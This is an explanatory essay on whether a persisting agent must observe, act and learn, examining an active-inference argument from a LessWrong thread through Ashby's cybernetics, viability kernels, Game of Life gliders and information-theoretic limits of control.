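# Why a persisting agent must observe and act: the argument from environmental change and time lag

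## The argument and the terms it uses

Living things survive only within narrow limits. A human body needs an internal temperature near 37 °C and fails if it gets a few degrees warmer or colder. A bacterium can burst when the water around it suddenly becomes less salty. The surroundings also keep changing. People have long concluded from these two facts that anything that lasts must sense what is happening and act on it. The idea appears in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), control theory (the mathematics of steering a system by feedback) and theoretical biology. Some proponents add that whatever lasts must also contain a model of its surroundings, make inferences about them, or learn. Each of these additions is a separate claim with its own evidence, though people often treat them as one.

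*Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024), a July 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, asks what an agent is and whether the parts of agency could exist separately in AI systems. A comment by edbs briefly states the whole argument. To answer the first question, it draws on the literature on active inference, a theory of perception and action that grew from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. On this view, an agent is first of all a boundary that lasts. The boundary separates inside from outside statistically, in the sense that once you know its state, knowing the outside gives you no more information about the inside. To persist, edbs wrote, an agent "needs to have the capacity to observe and learn about its environment". According to edbs, this can be shown mathematically, but the mathematics was too complex to go into in the comment.

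Another commenter asked for a citation. This reader had gone looking for the proof a couple of years earlier and had come back with one section of one Friston paper. It contained an example system that did not obviously generalise, and it left unclear what exactly the statistical separation was conditional on. Hundreds of enthusiastic citations led back to that one spot. (Steven Byrnes objected separately, with an imagined bacterium in a perfectly uniform environment.)

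In the reply, edbs gave an intuitive argument and then listed three papers by Friston, alone or with colleagues, describing one as "very heuristic, not really a proof" and the other two as more formal. The argument was a sketch in a comment thread, and it is fair to judge it as one. edbs thought a formal proof would be valuable but found the point clear enough to assume without one.

### The five steps

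The sketch has four bullet points. The third contains two claims that need quite different support, so it is better to split it and count five steps.

1. The environment varies. It is sometimes warmer and sometimes colder, sometimes full of glucose and sometimes full of salt.
2. An agent can persist only in some states. Outside them its matter remains, but the pattern that made it this agent dissolves into the surroundings.
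3. So the agent must be able to observe its surroundings and to act, in order to steer into the states where it persists.
4. Even a purely reactive agent must act as if it were making inferences, because the time between receiving an observation and needing to act on it varies.
5. The environment also keeps changing, so whatever model the agent uses goes out of date. Its steering then goes wrong, and it dies.

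Steps 1 and 2 are premises that few people would dispute. Step 3 is an inference, and whether it follows depends largely on what "must" means. The sensible reading is that observing and acting are each necessary. If the agent stopped doing either and nothing else changed, it would drift out of the states it can survive in. Steps 1 and 2 alone do not establish this, because the environment might vary too little to threaten the agent, or so regularly that a fixed routine would be enough. Step 3 therefore needs another premise about how strong and how unpredictable the variation is.

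Step 4 is the strangest of the five steps and the most compressed. One could accept that an agent must react to what it senses and still see no reason to call the reaction inference. The step's reason is a time lag, which edbs restates by saying that an agent must be a control system that copes with delay. But many control systems cope with delay, and the step needs further argument to show that this involves anything like weighing evidence.

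Step 5 uses the word "model" without introducing it. The earlier steps cover observing, acting and behaving as if inferring, but none of them establishes that the agent contains a model that could go out of date. The step would still work if the agent just followed a fixed rule for turning observations into actions and that rule stopped working. The sketch also omits its conclusion, which is that if a fixed rule eventually kills the agent, an agent that lasts must be able to change its rule. This is what "learn" refers to in the claim that started the exchange.

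The argument applies only to agents that last without help. edbs accepted that a very hard rock can also last, but denied that a rock is an agent. A computer program has a boundary of a sort, but people do much of the work of protecting it, and edbs agreed later in the thread that systems humans build and maintain need not fit the theory.

### An older version

Most of this argument is decades older than active inference. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, set out a version in *Design for a Brain* (1952). He used the term "essential variables" for quantities, such as body temperature or blood sugar, that must stay within certain limits for an animal to live. He defined behaviour as adaptive when it keeps those variables within their limits. He deliberately left purposes and beliefs out of the definition because he wanted an account that would apply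 equally to animals and machines.

He also described two feedback loops between an organism and its environment. The animal constantly reacts to its surroundings through the first. The second operates only when an essential variable leaves its limits, and it changes how the animal reacts. If that change fails to bring the variable back, another follows, and so on until one works. The first loop corresponds roughly to step 3, and the second to what step 5 requires. The language of inference in step 4 comes from the later literature.

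In step 3 the agent observes its surroundings, whereas in Ashby's scheme the occasional loop responds to the animal's own condition, and this difference matters for everything afterwards. That loop only needs something to register the fall in blood sugar, whatever caused it. An organism might therefore regulate itself well while sensing very little of the world outside.

### The terms, on a heated room

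One example is a heated room where someone is raising seedlings that die below 10 °C or above 30 °C. The system is the room, its heater and the seedlings.

The *state* of a system is what one would need to know about it now to work out what it does next, given what will happen to it from outside. For the room, this is mainly the air temperature, though a more careful description would add the temperature of the walls, which store heat. The *viable set* is the set of states in which the system still exists as the kind of thing it is. For a room of live seedlings, these are the temperatures from 10 to 30 °C. To *persist* is to stay in the viable set over a chosen period, such as the six weeks before planting out. The definition must include a period because hardly anything persists over a long enough stretch.

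A *disturbance* is a change from outside that the system did not choose and that pushes the state, such as a frosty night or a visitor leaving the door open. An *observation* is an input that depends on the state of the environment or the system, such as a thermometer reading. An *action* is an output that changes the state of the system or its environment, in this case heat from the heater. The *controller* is the part that turns observations into actions, in this case the thermostat.

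If a timer replaces the thermostat and runs the heater from ten at night until six in the morning, whatever the temperature, the result is *blind action*, action that depends on no observation. It can still work well, because whoever set the timer knew that nights are cold and chose the hours accordingly. Similarly, natural selection can give organisms a routine that suits their usual conditions. So the success of a routine does not show that the system following it observes anything.

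Unlike a timer, a *memoryless* or *reactive* system responds to what it observes, but its action depends only on its latest observation. A thermostat that switches the heater on whenever the reading is below 20 °C, and off otherwise, is memoryless. Most real thermostats have a small memory. To avoid switching on and off every few seconds, they might turn the heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, so at 20 °C the output depends on whether the heater was already running.

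An ordinary thermostat measures only the temperature inside the room. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby called such a system error-controlled and pointed out that it can never be perfect, because the temperature must deviate slightly from its target before the controller can respond. An outdoor thermometer would detect the cold before the room lost any heat.

That contrast helps to separate two lags that the wording of step 4 blurs. *Latency* is the delay between an event and the first action that can respond to it. For example, the thermometer takes a few minutes to register a draught, and the heater takes a few more to warm up. *Advance notice* is the time between an observation and the moment when action is needed, as when the outdoor thermometer falls an hour before the seedlings are in danger. Read literally, the time between receiving an observation and needing to act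 on it is advance notice, but the gloss about control systems that contend with lag sounds more like latency. Latency hinders a response while advance notice helps it, and the two may support different conclusions.

The room also shows how step 5 differs from step 1. One thermostat setting can handle every cold night. But suppose a builder replaces the heater with a unit that blows cold air when it receives the old "on" signal. The thermostat then cools the room when it is already too cold, and more accurate measurement does not help. Keeping the room warm now requires *learning*, which here means a lasting change in the rule that maps observations to actions. A change in the state that the rule acts on, such as a new temperature reading, does not count as learning.

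### Evidence, uncertainty and bits

To judge whether a system behaves as if it were making inferences, one needs a standard for what inference is. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after a piece of evidence:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose someone leaves the seedling room window open one night in ten. A thermometer reading is below 18 °C four times out of five when the window is open and one time out of five when it is shut. Tonight's reading is below 18 °C. How likely is it that the window is open?

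Out of a hundred nights, the window is open on 10, and 8 of those produce a cold reading. It is shut on the other 90, and 18 of those also produce a cold reading. So 8 of the 26 cold readings come from an open window, and a cold reading raises the probability that the window is open from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent. The window is still more likely shut than open, because it is rarely open.

Suppose a second check the same night is also cold. If the second reading depends only on the window, and not on the first reading, the same calculation can be repeated from the updated probability, which rises to 64 per cent. A person who reasons this way might do nothing after the first cold reading and close the window after the second. A memoryless thermostat responds to both readings identically. An observer can still describe it as drawing a conclusion from each reading, but only by assuming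 that it starts from the same 10 per cent every time. *As-if inference* means behaviour that an observer can consistently describe as updating beliefs on evidence, whatever the mechanism. The difficulty is whether such a description is worth anything.

The amount of uncertainty also has a measure. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon defined the *entropy* of a set of possibilities with probabilities p as

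H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the possibilities. The unit is the *bit*, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single one out. The window, at 10 per cent open and 90 per cent shut, has an entropy of 0.47 bits: most of the time one can guess right without looking.

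An observation can leave an observer less certain than before. After the first cold reading, the entropy of the window is 0.89 bits, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss. A warm reading would have lowered it to 0.18 bits. Readings are cold on 26% of nights and warm on 74%, so the average entropy after a reading is 0.36 bits, about 0.1 bits less than before. This average reduction is the *mutual information* between the thermometer and the window, and it is never negative. edbs proposed testing for agency by tracking how mutual information flows between a thing's inside and outside, a measurement the comment described as conveniently easy for a computer program.

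The state of the system also has an entropy, which stays low when the system persists by keeping to a small viable set. Suppose the unheated room is equally likely, over the season, to show any of 32 whole-degree readings, which gives an entropy of 5 bits. If the thermostat holds the room to 4 equally likely readings, the entropy is 2 bits. Much of the mathematics of regulation is about what it takes to remove those 3 bits.

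### A system with one variable

The room is good for fixing words but too complicated for proofs. For those it helps to have the simplest system that can still fail to persist. Its state is a single number x, which one can think of as the distance from some ideal value, and it changes from one minute to the next by the rule

next state = a × present state + action + disturbance

The disturbance can be any number between −1 and 1, and the system does not control which. The viable set is a range around zero, for instance from −5 to 5. Because the disturbances are limited in size, one can ask whether the system persists under *every* possible sequence of them. If their size were unlimited, the answer would always be no, since a single large disturbance could push the system out of any range.

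The number a, which is positive here, is the factor by which a deviation is multiplied each minute when nothing acts on it. When a is below 1, deviations fade. If a is 0.5, a state of 4 becomes 2 and then 1. A room that has warmed above its usual temperature behaves like this, because it loses heat faster the warmer it is. New disturbances keep arriving, but their combined effect is bounded. If the state is within a distance B of zero, then a minute later it is within aB + 1, which is no more than B as long as B is at least 1/(1 − a). If a is 0.5, this limit is 2, and a system that starts within 2 of zero stays there forever. If a is 0.9, the limit is 10.

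When a is above 1, deviations grow. For example, a broom balanced upright on a palm falls faster the further it leans. If a is 2, a single push of 0.01 grows into a deviation of more than 10 in ten minutes, even with no further disturbance. When a is exactly 1, deviations neither fade nor grow, so disturbances add up. A push of 1 each minute in the same direction moves the state 10 away from zero in ten minutes. If a coin toss decides each minute whether the push is +1 or −1, the state typically takes around a hundred minutes to get that far.

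All five steps can be expressed in this system. The disturbance term represents the variation in step 1, and the range from −5 to 5 represents step 2. Step 3 concerns whether the action term can stay at zero, can follow a schedule fixed in advance, or must depend on an observation of the state. For step 4, a latency of three minutes means the action can depend only on states at least three minutes old, while advance notice would mean learning of a disturbance before it occurs. For step 5, we can vary a over time or reverse the effect of the action, as the builder did with the heater.

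Suppose a is 0.5, the action is always zero, and the system starts at zero. Steps 1 and 2 are both true, because the environment varies and only some states are viable. But the state never moves more than 2 from zero, so the system persists indefinitely without observing or acting. If a is 2 instead, a steady disturbance of 1 moves the state to 1, then 3, then 7, and the system is outside its viable set after three minutes.

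## What counts as persisting

The range from −5 to 5 in the one-variable system was stipulated, but a bacterium or a rock comes with no such range. Making step 2 exact requires specifying what persists, for how long and with what probability, and what determines the limits of the viable set.

### Pattern, individual and lineage

A pattern can persist while the matter that carries it changes. For example, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each on or off, that all update together. An on cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an off cell turns on if exactly three are. *GOL in GOL in HOL* (2025), a paper on circuits in the Game of Life, explains that the glider, a pattern of five on cells, regains its shape after four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. After eight steps it occupies none of the cells it started on. When a glider hits something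 and breaks up, the pattern ends but the grid loses no cells, just as a body loses no atoms at the moment of death.

Biologists don't agree on how much a pattern can change before it counts as gone, even when the pattern is a cell. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025), in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*, found that many computer models of cells never define when the cell dies, and that the rest use inconsistent criteria. Death is also hard to define in real cells. Researchers used to think that a cell had committed itself to apoptosis, a form of programmed death, once the outer membranes of its mitochondria became porous, but the cell can recover if enough mitochondria survive to repopulate it. Some white blood cells stay active for a while after expelling their own DNA to trap microbes. An unclear boundary does little to weaken step 2, though, which needs only some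 states clearly inside the viable set and some clearly outside.

The choice between an individual and a lineage matters more. A population of bacteria in a flask persists if its cells divide at least as fast as the flow washes them out, even if each cell is short-lived. McShaffrey and colleagues point out that one common kind of metabolic model describes the population, so it includes the death of individual cells only implicitly. A lineage is in its viable set as long as at least one member is alive. It can stay there without any member observing anything, by producing varied offspring, some of which happen to suit whatever conditions arise. Steps 3 to 5 are about an agent that steers and dies, so the agent is most naturally read as an individual.

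### For ever, or for a while

A system can be inside its viable set and still be certain to leave it. McShaffrey and colleagues call a state asymptotically viable if a system starting there never leaves the viable set, and transiently viable if it leaves after a finite time. A yeast cell with glucose but no other nutrients is transiently viable: it is alive, but its metabolism produces reactive compounds that will kill it. Even a system heading towards a healthy resting state can die, because its path may cross the limits of the viable set on the way. Moderate DNA damage, for example, is sometimes recoverable and sometimes fatal. To find the line between recoverable and fatal states in such a model, one finds the point where a path just touches the limit and turns back, then traces that path backwards in time.

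Requiring a system to survive for ever is too strict when chance is involved. Suppose each day brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal accident. The probability that the system survives is 99 per cent over ten days, 90 per cent over 105 days and 69 per cent over a year. The probability that it survives for ever is zero. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, therefore require the system to respect its limits at a chosen confidence level, such as 90 or 99 per cent.

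This affects what "must" means in step 3. Seedlings in an unheated room may well survive one mild week but will almost certainly not survive a winter. Whether they need a thermostat depends on how long they have to survive and how much risk the gardener will accept.

### Regulating sets and viability kernels

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, give a compact definition for the case without chance. They use it to prove a theorem about reading beliefs into a regulator, which belongs to a later section, but it is useful by itself. Let x be the state of the system and y the state of its environment. A fixed rule takes each pair (x, y) to the next pair. Some pairs are good, which here means that the system is viable in them. A *regulating set* is a set R of pairs such that

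1. R contains at least one pair,
2. every pair in R is good, and
3. whenever the present pair is in R, the next pair is in R too.

A system that starts in a regulating set R stays viable forever. The union of regulating sets is also a regulating set, so there is always a largest one.

Suppose the one-variable system has a equal to 2 and takes no action, in an environment that pushes by +1 and −1 in turn. The environment has two states, one for each possible next push. If x is −1/3 when the next push is +1, it moves to 1/3, and the push of −1 then returns it to −1/3. These two pairs of x and next push form the only regulating set, because any deviation from this cycle doubles every minute. If x is 1/3 but the next push is +1, the system passes through 5/3 and 7/3 and is outside its viable set after three minutes. The definition uses pairs because whether the system persists from a given state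 can depend on the state of the environment.

Adding a controller whose action is −2 times the state cancels the doubling. The next state then equals the push, and the largest regulating set is the whole range from −5 to 5. Both versions count as regulated under the definition, but the one without the controller survives only from two exact starting points, and the slightest error makes it fail. The existence of a regulating set is therefore weak evidence that a system can maintain itself, and the set's size is better evidence.

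The *viability kernel*, a concept from the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory, is the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system viable for ever. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) explains that decision makers can use the kernel to identify which starting points still allow an acceptable future.

Suppose a is 2, there are no disturbances, and the action can be at most 3 in either direction. At a state of 3, the strongest action just holds the system in place, since 2 × 3 − 3 = 3. At 4, the strongest action leads to 5, which is still viable, but from 5 it leads to 7, which is not. So 4 lies in the viable set but outside the kernel, which runs from −3 to 3. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) computes such kernels by removing every action that leads out of the current set, then every state that has no action left, and repeating until nothing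 changes. In this example, the upper limit shrinks from 5 to 4, 3.5, 3.25 and so on towards 3.

When there are disturbances, a single strategy has to work against every possible sequence of them. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) calls the set of states for which such a strategy exists the robust viability kernel. If each disturbance can be anything between −1 and 1, the kernel in the example shrinks to the range from −2 to 2. The system needs a push down at 2 and a push up at −2. A suitable action exists for every state in the kernel, but the system may have no way to tell which action that is.

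The kernel leaves the choice of action open, whereas a regulating set is defined for a given controller. Once the controller is fixed, no actions are left to choose, and the kernel of the system and its environment together is the largest regulating set. If the kernel is empty, as it presumably is for every mortal creature, one can still look for the states with the longest finite "life expectation", which *The method of characteristics revisited* defines for this case.

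### Who sets the limits

The argument so far takes the viable set as known. A thermostat's designer chooses this set, but Virgo and colleagues regard an organism's viable set as something a biologist imposes, a stand-in for knowledge or a hypothesis about the organism's evolutionary history.

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) measure entropy instead of specifying the set of viable states. A system with high entropy has little chance of being in any particular small set of states, and viable sets are very small. They cite an estimate that only about one in 2 to the power of 46 million arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms makes a living bacterium. But a system with low entropy may not be viable, or may have become a different kind of thing. A human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a human who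 turned into a rhinoceros would still count as persisting. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the scientist still has to choose the measure.

In *Deriving the Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) derived the limits within which a glider persists from the dynamics of the Game of Life alone. They began with the smallest events, in which a cell and its eight neighbours determine whether the cell turns on, turns off or stays as it is, and traced which events supply the conditions for which others. At the glider's edge, where the outcome depends on unknown surrounding cells, they left those cells open. From the resulting network of 352 events and 5,912 links, they recovered the 16 forms a glider can take, counting rotations and mirror images, and every arrangement of neighbouring cells that turns one form into another.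 Any other arrangement destroys the glider.

To count the outcomes, they considered a glider with two surrounding layers of cells. The second layer is included because it affects the cells in the first, which the glider moves into. These 78 cells have about 3 × 10²³ possible patterns. About 1.4 × 10¹⁷ of them have a glider in the middle, and in roughly one in 786 of those the glider is still there a step later. The ratio exaggerates the danger in practice because it weights all possible surroundings equally, and most are crowded. A lone glider on an empty grid lasts forever, and the states of this kind form a regulating set.

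Beer and colleagues did not choose these limits one by one, but they acknowledge that the result depends partly on the observer. They counted any disruption of the glider's organisation as death, and the limits would have moved if they had allowed a glider to re-form immediately. They also note that the glider is not sensitive to the second layer of cells, although that layer helps to determine the limits. A system can therefore have exact limits that it cannot detect. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, extended the method to a broader class of grid worlds, but nobody can yet derive the limits for a real cell.

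### The rock

A rock satisfies steps 1 and 2. The weather around it varies, and only some states count as that rock, since it could melt or crumble into sand. Yet it may last for millions of years without sensors or a controller. The Game of Life has a similar object called the block, a square of four on cells. Each cell has three on neighbours, so the block never changes. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are autopoietic, which roughly means that their processes produce the parts and the boundary that keep those processes going. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Beer's finding that the block satisfies their two conditions just as the glider does. So requiring self-production does not obviously exclude rocks.

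In the LessWrong thread, edbs gave two reasons why a rock is not an agent. First, it has no interior separate from its surface. A push on the surface travels through the whole rock, and cutting off a layer exposes more rock, whereas an animal that loses its surface usually dies. Second, acting requires some change, and a rock is too rigid to change itself. A cubic metre of air has the opposite problem, with plenty of interior states but no lasting boundary. From these two cases, edbs concluded that agents have to be something like a liquid.

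Another commenter objected that one can draw a boundary at the rock's surface too, because the inside is independent of the outside given the state of the surface, and the definition requires nothing more. The objection seems right. Signals also pass through a bacterium's membrane, and nobody concludes that the bacterium has no interior. A rock's inside can also differ from its surface. Heat takes days to reach the middle of a cubic metre of granite, so the core's temperature partly reflects earlier weather.

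The same commenter tests definitions of agency by checking whether they count black holes as agents, and thought this one probably did. A black hole has a boundary and lasts, and its internal state does not correspond one-to-one with what has fallen in. edbs speculated in reply that a black hole might be an agent that acts only internally and no longer needs to protect itself from its environment. If so, the definition stands but step 3 fails, because such an agent would persist without steering.

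A reply to another post, *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, proposes robustness as the criterion instead, because a hammer destroys a rock but only injures a person. But a month without water kills a person and leaves a rock intact. A thing can persist against some disturbances and not others, so no single scale puts people above rocks.

### Is the argument circular?

According to edbs, becoming a very hard rock "involves stopping being an agent". If "agent" means something that persists by observing and acting, then step 3 is true by definition, whether or not the environment varies.

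One option is to define the systems without mentioning observation, by limiting the argument to those that would leave their viable set within the period if their own activity stopped. This excludes a rock, which has no such activity, but includes a bacterium. The need for action is then part of the definition, but whether that action must depend on observation remains an open question, so the claim that it must is worth testing and could be false.

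Kolchinsky and Wolpert offer a test for any system, which is to scramble the match between the system and its surroundings, leave everything else alone, and see whether the system survives less well. Rocks swapped between fields are no more likely to have crumbled after a year. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air are in much the same condition an hour later. But if you move birds that have hidden food to random places in a forest, more of them die within the year, because their memories no longer match their surroundings.

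In a small simulation, food was in one of five places in a row, and an agent started in the middle knowing exactly where the food was. The agent could eat from one place away, so it did not need to distinguish between the three middle places. Of its 2.32 bits of information about the food, only 1.37 affected its survival. An agent can therefore have information about its environment that does not help it persist.

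The hurricane is a harder case for edbs than the rock. It is fluid, has an interior, changes constantly, and lasts only while energy flows through it, so neither of the reasons for excluding the rock applies. The result for the hurricane does depend on the surroundings that Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose, since a hurricane moved over land would soon weaken. But it would weaken because it had lost its warm water, and there is no sign that it had been using information to find any.

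They suggest calling a system an autonomous agent to the extent that its survival depends on information it has. This definition again makes it trivial that agents need information, but it allows experiments to determine which persisting things are agents. The rock and the hurricane show that persistence alone does not make something an agent.

### Systems that others keep going

A car that a mechanic services every year may last decades longer than an identical car that nobody services, even though both behave the same way. The argument covers only things that last without help, so it excludes the serviced car. This restriction is reasonable but hard to apply, because help comes in degrees. People feed laboratory mice and keep them warm, and few would say that this stops a mouse from being an agent.

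Applying the point to AI, one commenter in the thread suggested that someone could connect a question-answering system to a mechanism that acts on its answers, so that the two together hold some quantity steady, for example in content recommendation. Such a system might do serious harm without any drive to preserve itself. edbs agreed, and classed AI systems that people maintain as powerful tools rather than really as agents. edbs argued that an AI that could improve itself entirely on its own would be different because it would have a boundary to maintain.

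Whether a persisting system does its own observing and acting can depend on where one draws its boundary. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a person with an artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood glucose and delivers insulin. If the system is the person alone, the environment does the observing and acting that control the glucose. If the system includes the device, the system does both, though the glucose stays within the same limits. A regulating set shows that the system and environment together stay viable, but not which of them is responsible, because its definition treats the two alike, as Virgo and colleagues point out. Step 3 can therefore hold for a system together with its caretaker and fail for the system alone.

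## When a changing environment makes observation necessary

According to step 3, an agent in a varying environment must both observe and act. We can test this in the one-variable system by removing observation and action separately and working out what happens. The system's next state is *a* times the present state, plus the action, plus a disturbance between −1 and 1. We take the viable set to run from −4 to 4.

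### Doing nothing

Suppose the action is always zero. When *a* is 0.5, the limit of 1/(1 − a) on how far the state can get from zero is well inside the viable set, so the system persists forever. When *a* is 0.9, the limit is outside the viable set and the system can fail, because five pushes of 1 in a row take the state from zero to 4.1.

The system may take a long time to fail, though. If each push is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, the state stays within about 2.6 of zero for 95 per cent of the time. The system will then usually last for hours, because only a long run of pushes in the same direction is dangerous.

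When *a* is 1 or more, there is no limit, so no viable set is wide enough. A system can safely do nothing forever exactly when *a* is below 1 and the distance w from zero to the edge of the viable set is at least D/(1 − a), where D is the size of the largest disturbance.

A body can also make D smaller without sensing anything. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby gives the examples of a tortoise's shell, a tree's bark and a seal's blubber, which let almost none of the effect of a great variety of blows, bites and chills reach the tissue inside. He contrasts them with a fencer in a duel, who wears no armour and has to watch the opponent closely. The mathematics doesn't settle how often passive blocking is enough for survival, but Ashby thought that it occasionally is and that organisms more commonly need something further.

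### Acting without observing

Suppose now that every disturbance lies between 1 and 3, as if every night were cold. With *a* at 0.5, the system, if left alone, will drift to somewhere between 2 and 6 and may well leave its viable set. A constant action of −2 brings it back to within 2 of zero, so the system needs to act but doesn't need to observe. The timer in the seedling room works the same way, by cancelling the predictable part of the disturbance.

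Blind action can't narrow the spread of states the system might be in. Suppose two copies of the system start in slightly different states and receive the same disturbances. A blind schedule adds the same action to both, so it doesn't change the gap between them, which is multiplied by *a* every minute. If *a* is above 1, the gap eventually exceeds the width of the viable set, and no schedule can keep both copies inside it.

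Disturbances that differ add to the spread of possible states. If these states now span a width *S*, a minute later they span *aS* + 2, whatever the action. When *a* is 0.9, this width grows towards 20, so a blind schedule is no better than doing nothing. Choosing actions at random would only increase the spread.

D should therefore stand for the part of the disturbance that nobody can predict. A violent but perfectly regular environment may demand strong actions and no observation at all, provided the system's schedule stays in step with it. (Observing without acting is no use here, since it leaves the state exactly where it was.)

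### Having enough responses

People often cite Ashby's *law of requisite variety* to support claims like step 3. He introduced it as a game in which a disturbance moves first, the regulator sees the move and responds, and a table gives the outcome. In the table below, the disturbance is a push of 1 to 6, and the regulator can do nothing or subtract 3.

| Push | Outcome if it does nothing | Outcome if it subtracts 3 |
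|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 |

A regulator that always gives the same response lets through six different outcomes. One that ignores pushes of 1 to 3 and subtracts 3 from the rest leaves only the outcomes 1, 2 and 3. No rule can leave fewer, because no outcome appears twice in a column, so each response can turn only one push into any given outcome. With two responses, each outcome can come from at most two pushes, so six pushes need at least three outcomes. By the same reasoning, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. In bits, the variety left in this example is at least log₂ 6 − log₂ 2 = 1.58.

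The proof requires that no outcome appear twice in a column, which is true whenever the action simply adds to the state. Where outcomes repeat, the body or the surroundings absorb some of the variety, so the controller doesn't have to. If each outcome appears k times in a column, Ashby's minimum falls to r/(kc). Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that a controller does not always need as much variety as its disturbances, contrary to a popular version of the law that leaves out repeated outcomes. It gives the example of a bacterium that copes with many kinds of threat by moving randomly either more or less.

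The law assumes that the regulator already knows the push, and limits what a regulator with a small repertoire can do, so it doesn't show that a regulator must observe. If the regulator in the table chose its response by tossing a coin, there would be nine possible outcomes, from −2 to 6, instead of three.

Ashby's second version of the law, in terms of entropy, does bear on observation. Under a similar condition, he showed that

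entropy of outcome ≥ entropy of disturbance + entropy of response given disturbance − entropy of response

The last two terms sum to the negative of the mutual information between the disturbance and the response. A blind regulator's responses carry no information about the disturbance, so it can't bring the entropy of the outcome below that of the disturbance.

### What an observation is worth

Some blind actions do narrow the spread of states. Squeezing a spring-loaded door shut works wherever the door happens to be. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, therefore compared a controller that observes with the best possible blind one. They showed that

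reduction in entropy ≤ greatest reduction by blind action + mutual information between state and action

where the reduction is the fall in the entropy of the state over one step. Each bit of information about the state can remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what blind action could remove.

Touchette and Lloyd (2004) gave a short proof of the bound in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Once a controller has made an observation and chosen its action, it takes the same action for every state it hasn't ruled out. It is then in effect a blind controller facing a narrower set of possibilities. The observation has already reduced the uncertainty, on average, by the mutual information. The action can then reduce it by at most the largest reduction any blind action can achieve from any starting distribution. The bound is the sum of these two amounts.

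The thermostat in the seedling room had to turn 32 equally likely temperatures into 4, and so remove 3 bits. If its actions can only shift the temperature up or down, the blind term is zero and it needs at least 3 bits of information. It could get them by distinguishing eight four-degree bands, then shift each band to the same four temperatures. In a real room, heat loss removes some of the 3 bits without any observation.

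The blind term also means that a fall in entropy doesn't prove that anything is observing. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a LessWrong guide to the bound, compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs make the sound at the ear less variable without measuring it, whereas the headphones measure the incoming sound and produce its inverse.

The guide also describes a game in which a computer picks one of 32 five-bit strings at random and the player enters a string. If they match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs its own string. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. The best blind strategy lowers its entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. Seeing the first bit of the computer's string lets the player lower it to 4.85, seeing two bits to 4.63, and seeing all five to zero. The same calculation gives 2.83 for four bits, so the fifth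 bit alone removes nearly three bits of entropy. The bound limits the total reduction from observation, so one observed bit can reduce entropy by much more than the bit before it.

The bound is limited in two ways as an account of persistence. First, an agent can have low entropy without being viable, as in the example of the human who turned into a rhinoceros. Second, the bound covers only a single step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the multi-step version as very weak because it ignores the connection between earlier measurements and the present action.

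Still, the single-step bound is informative when every available action spreads the states. Touchette and Lloyd used the logistic map, a simple chaotic equation in which nearby starting points quickly separate. If even the action that spreads the states least doubles a small spread, the blind term is −1 bit, and the controller needs one bit of information per step to keep the entropy from rising. In their simulation, feedback switched on at step 50 held the state near a chosen point. When they switched it off at step 150, the chaotic motion returned at once.

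### How much observation an unstable system needs

In the one-variable system it is possible to work out exactly what a limited sensor can do. Suppose that each minute the controller receives one of N possible messages about the state. It can divide the range from −w to w into N equal parts, learn which part the state is in, and choose the action that will centre that part on zero. Each part extends w/N either side of its middle. A minute later it extends aw/N, and the disturbance adds up to 1. The state therefore stays within w of zero if

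w ≥ 1/(1 − a/N)

When N is 1, the only possible message carries no information, so the formula gives the limit for a system left alone. When N is 2, one yes-or-no reading a minute has the same effect as halving *a*. The formula works only if N is greater than *a*, because otherwise the parts grow faster than the controller can divide them.

Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* gives an example with *a* equal to 1.5. When the example is scaled to disturbances of up to 1, the controller subtracts 3 if the state is above zero and adds 3 otherwise. From the highest viable state, 4, the system goes to 6 − 3 = 3, and the worst disturbance takes it back to 4. From just above zero it goes to about −3, and at worst to −4. Without control, this system could leave its viable set in three minutes, but a controller with no memory keeps it there forever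 by observing only whether the state is above zero.

Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, explain why even the cleverest controller needs information at some minimum rate. A controller with n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ states, so it can choose between at most 2ⁿ actions. Meanwhile, the range of possible states grows by the factor *a* every minute. To stop this growth, the observations must divide the range by *a* on average, which takes at least log₂ a bits a minute. This is the *data-rate theorem*. In a linear system with several variables, the minimum is the sum of such terms over all the directions in which deviations grow.

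The minimum is 1 bit a minute for *a* = 2 and 0.26 bits a minute for *a* = 1.2. A controller can average less than 1 bit a minute by taking readings less often. When *a* is 1.2, the range grows by a factor of 1.73 in three minutes and 2.07 in four, so one yes-or-no reading every three minutes can keep the state bounded, but one every four minutes can't.

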